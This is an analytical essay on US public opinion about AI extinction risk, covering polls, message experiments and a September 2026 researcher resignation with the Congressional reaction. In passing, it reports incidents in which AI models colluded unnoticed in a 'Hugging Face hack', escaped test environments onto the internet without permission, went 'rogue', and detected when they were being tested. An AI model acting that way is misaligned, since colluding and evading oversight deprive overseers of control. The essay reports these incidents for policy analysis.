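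Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias were also more common after that spring than in the months just after ChatGPT's release, but interest in AI in general was growing. After allowing for that growth, searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright, slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League, and no clear change in searches for most other topics.

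Those who predicted that campaigners against present harms would lose their funding and their audience were wrong about 2023. The evidence doesn't show what foundations and legislators would have done without the warnings, and the grants might have been even larger.

A rival view is that worries about AI reinforce each other. Someone who hears that a company might lose control of its AI system has a new reason to distrust it, and may take reports of biased or careless products more seriously. Hoes and Gilardi found a hint of this in February, when headlines about existential risk also led people to rate AI as more capable of causing present harm, but the effect was weaker in June. Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber and colleagues found a similar pattern in concern about climate change during the pandemic. Attention to the climate fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but people who worried more about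 the virus did not worry less about the climate. If AI is similar, the distraction hypothesis may be partly right about news coverage but wrong about worry.

Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a "normal" technology, has said he was wrong to think that warnings of existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. He changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published, and he thinks safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work even though they rarely cooperate. Some people who fear extinction now have the opposite complaint, that the Trump administration associates the word "safety" with campaigns against bias and so stops listening before they get to extinction.

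### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. After the talk, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values rather well. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

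Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience anonymously before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody does much to impede the companies. People chose one of seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers for 89 of them. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

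Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. But only two experts changed their answers, so there is very little to explain. People who have followed a debate for years have usually made up their minds, which would account for the rest of the pattern. The survey also asked about earlier exposure only after the event, and an hour with Soares may have changed how much exposure people counted as "a little".

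The Harvard audience was very unusual. Its estimate was around 50% even before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5% on a similar question, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, and afterwards 96% did. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

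There was also no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if the audience tended to move upwards as they would be if moves up and down were equally likely. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but there are others. After an hour of hearing that everyone may die, some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the polls were anonymous. Forty people answered only the first poll, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the true shift was smaller. Nobody polled the audience again a month later to see whether the shift had lasted. Kestin and Soares had also both been on stage. They list most of these problems themselves.

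Respondents also became more confident in their estimates, particularly the newcomers. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had gained clarity. It may be, but a persuasive talk for a false conclusion would also make people more confident.

Short written arguments have much less effect. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, most of whom read one of eleven short arguments and gave a probability of catastrophe before and after. Its report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, found that 20% raised their estimate in the main poll, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3%. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and people found it more compelling than most of the real ones. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument,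 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and the results look noisy. But the counterarguments made a large difference, and people who hear a warning will usually also hear LeCun's or Marcus's reply. Experiments that present only the warning therefore probably overestimate its effect in public debate.

The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll. This casts some doubt on the approach of the Center for AI Safety's statement, which relied on the authority of its signatories. The argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, which may have reassured respondents, whose own estimates already averaged 24%.

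The tone of a warning also matters. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, one read a hopeful article about efforts to prevent it, one read a mixture and one was a control group. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave existential risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. This support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they thought regulation would work, but the differences between the articles were too small to be reliable.

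Johanna warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the text could have contributed to the effects. Still, the experiment had a control group, and it gives some reason to think that a written warning can change people's views on policy as well as on risk. It gives less reason to expect people to act, since those who read the frightening or the hopeful article said they were more likely to look up information or talk to someone about AI risk, but the effects were fairly small.

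### From worry to action

Worried voters affect politics only if some of them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children rather than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, which want to mobilise the public and are not neutral. But Trippenbach and colleagues believe that extinction is a real danger, so they are unlikely to have wanted this conclusion.

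An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Having to choose prevented people from calling everything important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last.

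Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results the theme was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also a small sample of what people might say about extinction. A single weak message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and the wording of one message could have changed the average for existential risk too.

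A ranking also cannot show how far any message would move people, because the six themes could have come out in the same order whether all of them or none of them would have led people to protest. The test measured which messages people preferred when they were asked only to imagine acting.

Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about AI directly, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% express concern about loss of control in various polls, including this one. People seem to worry about losing control of AI roughly as much as about their jobs, yet find it a weaker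 reason to act. A lack of concern about losing control therefore does not explain why existential risk did badly in the message test.

The survey also asked people to place themselves between the two opposed statements in each of 15 pairs, and a statistical procedure sorted the respondents into 20 groups. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups to campaigners because their members vote, follow the news and often take part in civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs, while "World Guardians" are older, more affluent and more worried about society as a whole. The data show that such people exist, but not that a campaign would influence them.

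Trippenbach and colleagues then looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but remained rare, and the Bletchley summit made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more when newspapers reported that people had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, above all in August 2025 after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

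This is suggestive, but "AI extinction" is an odd phrase to search for. Someone who had just heard Hinton on the radio would more likely search for his name. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict sustained mobilisation.

They offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages:

- **Avoidance of death:** people reminded that they will die tend to defend the beliefs they already hold and dismiss the message.
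- **Exponential growth bias:** people underestimate how quickly anything that keeps doubling will grow, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- **The self-reference effect:** people remember and engage with what they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that all three explanations are inferences from research on other subjects. The first fits their own data poorly. The stories that prompted the most searching were about death, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality. Johanna's frightening article also made people more willing to engage with the subject, although they found it less credible. The second explanation has a different problem. A forecast that AI will soon take most jobs also depends on rapid growth, yet messages about jobs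 did best.

The self-reference effect fits best and has some experimental support. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but stories about individual victims raised it more than stories about statistics, and readers found them more vivid. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same idea to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from their own childhoods.

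Their advice also assumes that pressure over present harms will produce rules that help against catastrophes. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, because separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause. After a chatbot suicide, legislators might require safety testing before release, independent audits and liability, which would also help with more dangerous systems. But legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit. The advice is also in tension with the argument from consent. Campaigners who believe that AI may kill everyone, but talk only about jobs because that works better, are not telling the public about the danger they most want to prevent. Finally, the advice assumes that warnings of extinction cannot mobilise many people, an assumption that was tested in September 2026 when a resignation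 went viral.

A larger experiment suggests that messages about jobs may not mobilise people either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who said that automation and AI would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. The pessimistic statement raised by 6.7 percentage points the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The other two statements reduced that willingness by 3 to 3.5 points.

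Battiston and colleagues then gave people a link to real petitions on the website Change.org. Across all groups, about 43% had said they would sign one, and about 3% did. The gap is partly an artefact, because the polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey. Even so, it is a good reason to distrust any study that measures mobilisation by asking people what they would do. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% would still amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on the policies people wanted. Trump's election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime probably contributed to this.

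In political videos about AI, promises may matter as much as warnings. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarises tests of more than a thousand political videos, in which populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The sample script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises viewers a new job, free health care and secure housing. Such a test can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the promises. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a Washington think tank, calls the claim about jobs false and objects that Blue Rose was testing Democratic campaign messages, not measuring opinion. The objection describes the tests fairly, but it doesn't show that the videos failed to persuade anyone.

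### Liberals, conservatives and the Hugging Face story

The experiments of 2024 and 2025 mostly studied the public as a whole, but by 2026 American liberals and conservatives had diverged. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* now reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned.

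The research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script as they listened. The July script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had never heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risk, which had sounded like fearmongering in July, now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

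This fits the AI Impacts result on expert opinion and the idea that people need something concrete. But it is weak evidence about how large the difference is. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" without giving figures or the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds. In August, for example, the script included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made some listeners less skeptical.

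In the first round, participants supported all six measures that Engagious described, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not restrain China, though most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

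Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a candidate's position on AI affects votes. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against pre-emption of state AI laws. Each person heard about the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district, who was described as holding one randomly chosen position. Candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana turned strongly against such candidates. Toscano and Stone advise treating what people say about switching votes with some skepticism.

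The pollsters asked voters about a small loss of control, but did not test warnings of extinction. In their survey, 69% of voters said an AI company should face major fines or penalties if its system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, and 70% said the same of a system that persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support in the five Republican-leaning states they sampled most heavily was within a few points of the national figures.

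## The September 2026 resignation and the response in Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training language models, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He said that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, and by the end of the week dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Coxon's warning was almost entirely about existential risk, yet existential risk had come last among six reasons to act in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

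### Eight days in September

Other insiders had already spoken up that summer. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. On 7 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. The Friday before, President Trump had deflected questions about AI safety by talking about China, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

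Coxon posted his message late on Tuesday 8 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers backed him. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years and that senior employees were generally the most concerned. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, wrote that people could irreversibly lose control of AI very soon and that most people could die. OpenAI announced that Christiano was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation.

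These replies confirmed less than many readers probably thought. Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what developers believe, and his colleagues are good witnesses to that. They are also well placed to judge the danger, but their agreement added no new evidence of it. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, whereas Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, so combining the two would overstate what Hubinger said about 2030.

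On Wednesday OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, because AI could speed up its own development and some of OpenAI's agents had already gone rogue. By then Coxon was giving interviews. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he says AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*. Many safety researchers avoid that comparison because it makes the danger sound like fiction.

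Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, responded on Thursday at a defence industry conference, saying it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and talks with the government could limit any harm. Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, since his department was in a legal dispute with the company over safeguards on military use of its models. He told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. In his reported remarks, he described how harm might be limited but gave no reason to think the developers' estimates are wrong.

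David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's planned share offering must wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. Anthropic declined to comment on that. A spokesperson told CNBC, without disputing Hubinger's estimate, that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

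### What members of Congress proposed

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on 11 September that most of the members calling for action were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into every AI system so that a person could turn it off. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan pointed to her FRONTIER Act, which would set up oversight of advanced models.

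Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". He said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Another Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, wrote that Congress could not ignore what was happening but that "we need AI to flourish". Moran was cautious about rules but not opposed to them, and had introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu.

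Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act already existed when Coxon resigned, Sanders had already proposed barring superintelligence, and Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on his legislation "for quite a while", so Coxon can't have caused these proposals. But according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from company staff and included lawmakers who rarely take a forceful part in debates about AI. Many of them were answering Coxon directly and within days, so he probably caused their statements.

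The warning had much less effect on what Congress did that month. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, planned to spend some of that time on a bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting broader rules for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create a select committee if his party won a majority. Some members disliked the idea because it might take work from existing committees, though most of Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance.

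Many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they took control of either chamber. Joe Morelle of New York called it "an enormous issue" that should be one of the top priorities of the next Congress. Such promises are easy to make before an election. Greg Landsman of Ohio thought the matter "so straightforward" because everyone, including the industry, wanted regulation. But people who want regulation can still disagree about who should write the rules, and that disagreement was the subject of a letter to the Senate the following week.

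### The coalition letter of 16 September

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, on 16 September. The full text is in ARI (2026), a publication of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that signed. The letter calls the summer's incidents with AI agents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" grounds for a strong response, and describes the risks to humanity as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". It asks for three things:

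- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models and their development, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should set a minimum and leave the states free to go further, so there should be no pre-emption of stronger state laws.

The signatories credit the companies with progress on voluntary agreements, but argue that these agreements cover only what the companies allow. They do not ask for a pause, and someone who does not believe AI could cause extinction could support all three demands because of the recorded incidents alone. This makes the letter more useful to legislators than Coxon's post. It also makes the letter easier for companies to oppose, because they can dispute how a standard should work without disputing that AI is dangerous.

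The signatories are relevant to the distraction hypothesis. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed, but so did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which have long campaigned about more ordinary harms to consumers and children. They evidently did not see talk of existential risk as a threat to that work. The Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against pre-emption, also signed.

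On the same day, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, including mandatory safeguards and a thorough testing system.

### Concern and salience before the warning

Three months before Coxon resigned, most voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction did not consider it a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

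Only about 2% of voters were therefore in both groups. People who thought AI would probably end humanity were only slightly more likely than everyone else to treat it as a top issue: roughly one in thirteen did, compared with about one in eighteen.

"Don't care" is still a harsh description of them. They may name prices and health care because politicians can do something about those, or call extinction likely without having thought much about it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, feared that only a crisis would make AI a more prominent issue. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans.

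### What changed after it

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question before and after the event, as Quinnipiac University did in March and September. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March, 55% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% did. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times.

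The two-point difference is well within sampling error. The March poll had a margin of 3.3 points, and if the September margin was similar, a true rise of more than about three points is unlikely. So neither Coxon's warning nor the summer's incidents produced a large increase in the number of Americans who expect AI to harm them personally. Quinnipiac's figure had changed much more before then, rising from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

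This question might not capture the most relevant effect, because a person can expect AI to help with everyday tasks and still fear that it will end humanity. In September Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI might threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. Quinnipiac had no equivalent question in March, when 80% said they were concerned about AI in general. Because the two questions differ, the lower September figure doesn't show that concern fell.

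Other pairs of polls invite the same mistake:

| Subject | Before the warning | After the warning | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in daily life | Quinnipiac, March: 55% expect more harm than good | Quinnipiac, September: 53% | Yes |
| Speed of AI | Pew, February: 63% say too quickly | AP-NORC, September: 64% say too fast | No |
| End of humanity | The Argument, May to June: 27% think extinction likely | Quinnipiac, September: 73% concerned about a threat to survival | No |

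The February figure on speed comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), where 16% chose "not sure". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the September figure, from an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the turn of May and June, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The questions and samples in these two polls differ too much to show that Republicans became less concerned over the summer. The polls do show that a majority already thought AI was moving too fast months before Coxon said so.

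YouGov's question about extinction is the only one that goes back to 2023. In April of that year, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Liberals have become much more worried since then, but conservatives have not. YouGov had already found an increase between March and June 2025, so the rise began more than a year before the resignation. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, is the best sign of a further rise. It found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Even if concern did grow quickly that month, the poll can't show how much of the increase was due to Coxon and how much to the incidents.

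*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data in November, compares five surveys and finds more people negative than positive about AI in every one. It offers limited evidence about the warning's effect because four of the surveys took place between March and July. The fifth, from October, found that 17% considered AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison. The article is better evidence that question wording affects responses. When Pew offered the answer "equally concerned and excited", 37% chose it. Using the same question, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% were more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, so that measure was nearly flat before September.

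Roser left out surveys of people who volunteer for online panels, because such surveys can be badly wrong. That rule would exclude YouGov's surveys. If a panel is biased in the same way each time, changes in its results over time may still be informative, even when any single result is not. But the evidence about fear of extinction is weaker than the evidence about attitudes to AI in general.

### Did AI become a more important issue?

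The September polls show a good deal about public concern over AI but almost nothing about how much the issue matters to people compared with others. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government's AI policy, but they rated each aim of that policy separately and never had to weigh AI against prices or health care. Nearly as many gave the same rating to protecting workers. Only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, which was the president's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

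*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of people polled disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Yet only slightly more respondents trusted the Democrats on the issue (23%) than the Republicans (21%), and 39% trusted neither party. Politicians had a reason to look for a popular position on AI, but neither party could yet count on the issue to win votes.

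The public was clearer on policy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. These answers are closer to the coalition's letter than to the Sanders and Casar proposal. They may overstate support for any real bill, because pollsters did not tell respondents what they would have to give up.

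### Why this warning spread

More senior people had already said most of what Coxon said. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post got 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about one million views in two days. Coxon's got about 150 times as many in the same time. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who saw each post was smaller than its view count, but the difference between the posts is still striking.

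Sharma's case is the most useful comparison because he left the same company only seven months earlier. The difference in response must be due to something that has changed since February, the message itself, or luck.

The most obvious change was the series of incidents. In the Hugging Face hack, several OpenAI models had worked together without their developers noticing. AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had also got out of their test environments and onto the internet without permission. These incidents made a warning about systems escaping human control easier to believe. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), security experts draw the more modest conclusion that the same events justify tighter oversight but not panic.

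However, most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face hack. The incidents may have helped Coxon reach a larger audience than Sharma did, but many voters might never have learned of them without him.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Polls show that opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, as Sharma was resigning. By September, according to a Reuters/Ipsos survey he cites, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Over the summer, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who belong to opposite parties and had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it. The level of opposition that polls find again depends on how the question is worded. In March, Quinnipiac found 65% against a data centre in their community,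 while an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey (2026) from about the same time found 49% against and 30% neutral.

A person who already resents the AI companies will more readily share a post that accuses them of recklessness, but this resentment has little to do with extinction. When Quinnipiac showed opponents of data centres a list of three possible reasons, 72% said electricity costs were among their reasons, 64% chose water use and 41% noise. The list did not include wider fears of AI, so we can't tell from it how many opponents had them. Data centres explain the political mood better than they explain why the panic was about extinction.

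Fear of job losses is another possible explanation for the wave. In March, 70% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found in its May survey that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and he imagined driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. These fears were widespread well before September, so they can't explain the wave's timing, but they gave many people a reason to want AI to slow down, whatever they thought about extinction.

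Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which hearing a claim repeated makes it seem more plausible, which leads people to repeat it more. A cascade can start for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour. Cascades spread true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon's 150 million views and Sharma's one million are not evidence of whether either was right.

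Two such cases from the same company in one year are too few to separate these causes. The order of events best fits the explanation that the public was already hostile to the industry, incidents made loss of control concrete, and an insider's post tied these together. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, also gave an immediate endorsement, which Sharma and Leike did not receive on this scale.

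### The messenger and his equity

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, but staff had to stay for six to receive any of their shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the timing may have cost him a great deal. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

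Coxon's financial sacrifice counters the common suspicion that people warn of AI doom for profit. Critics such as Marcus think that such warnings make AI companies look powerful and therefore valuable, which would benefit shareholders. Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI just as sharply. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but no evidence that his forecast is correct, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

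His position also helped with people who distrust the industry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Conservatives who shrug off Sam Altman's warnings of catastrophe, as participants in the Engagious groups did, may listen to a man who has just quit. Anthropic's reputation for caution made the accusation more surprising.

Coxon's comments to Axios were milder than his post. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners or skip steps in their oversight in the future. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. He also said that models were becoming harder to monitor, and that it had become "just a daily fact" of working with them that they can detect when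 someone is testing them. Readers who took "whistleblower" to mean that he had uncovered wrongdoing were mistaken, though the post's charge that neither company is acting responsibly can still be defended if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible.

### A warning without instructions

The journalist Ian Krietzberg said at the time that Coxon revealed no private information about either company. Taylor Lorenz, who writes about technology, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest version of the complaint. A friend who reports on the arts had asked Forlini what to do about the impending AI apocalypse, and Forlini found no answer in Coxon's post. Coxon had named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should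 resign. He mainly appealed to other researchers, asking them to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

The complaint is fair as far as the public is concerned. If the case for warning people rests on their right to consent to a shared risk, they need to know what they could choose instead. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement had the same gap, and in the following days other people on social media told readers to call their legislators.

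Forlini also suggests, less convincingly, that change might already have come if Coxon had been more specific. Members of Congress already had several bills to choose from and did not need another from him. The Hugging Face hack was a very specific example, and it had not led to a law either. Hubinger did make one specific claim about his employer, that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. This was probably the most useful statement of the week for legislators, because a committee can ask a company to show its plan.

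Forlini herself credits Coxon for his sacrifice and for making it easier for other researchers to speak. Fewer would come forward if each had to bring documents. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, was among those who came forward, writing in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down.

A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon "I think he's wrong" and added that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Despite rejecting Coxon's prediction, the lawmaker wanted Congress to get a better grip on AI and supported a select committee, partly to spare committee staff the work of learning about the subject.

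The loss of credibility may come later, because Coxon's post gives a memorable date, 2030. He attributed the warning to the people building AI and said only that it could come true by then, so humanity's survival until 2030 would not prove him wrong. Many people who saw the post will probably still think he was wrong.

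## The arguments for and against regulating before a catastrophe

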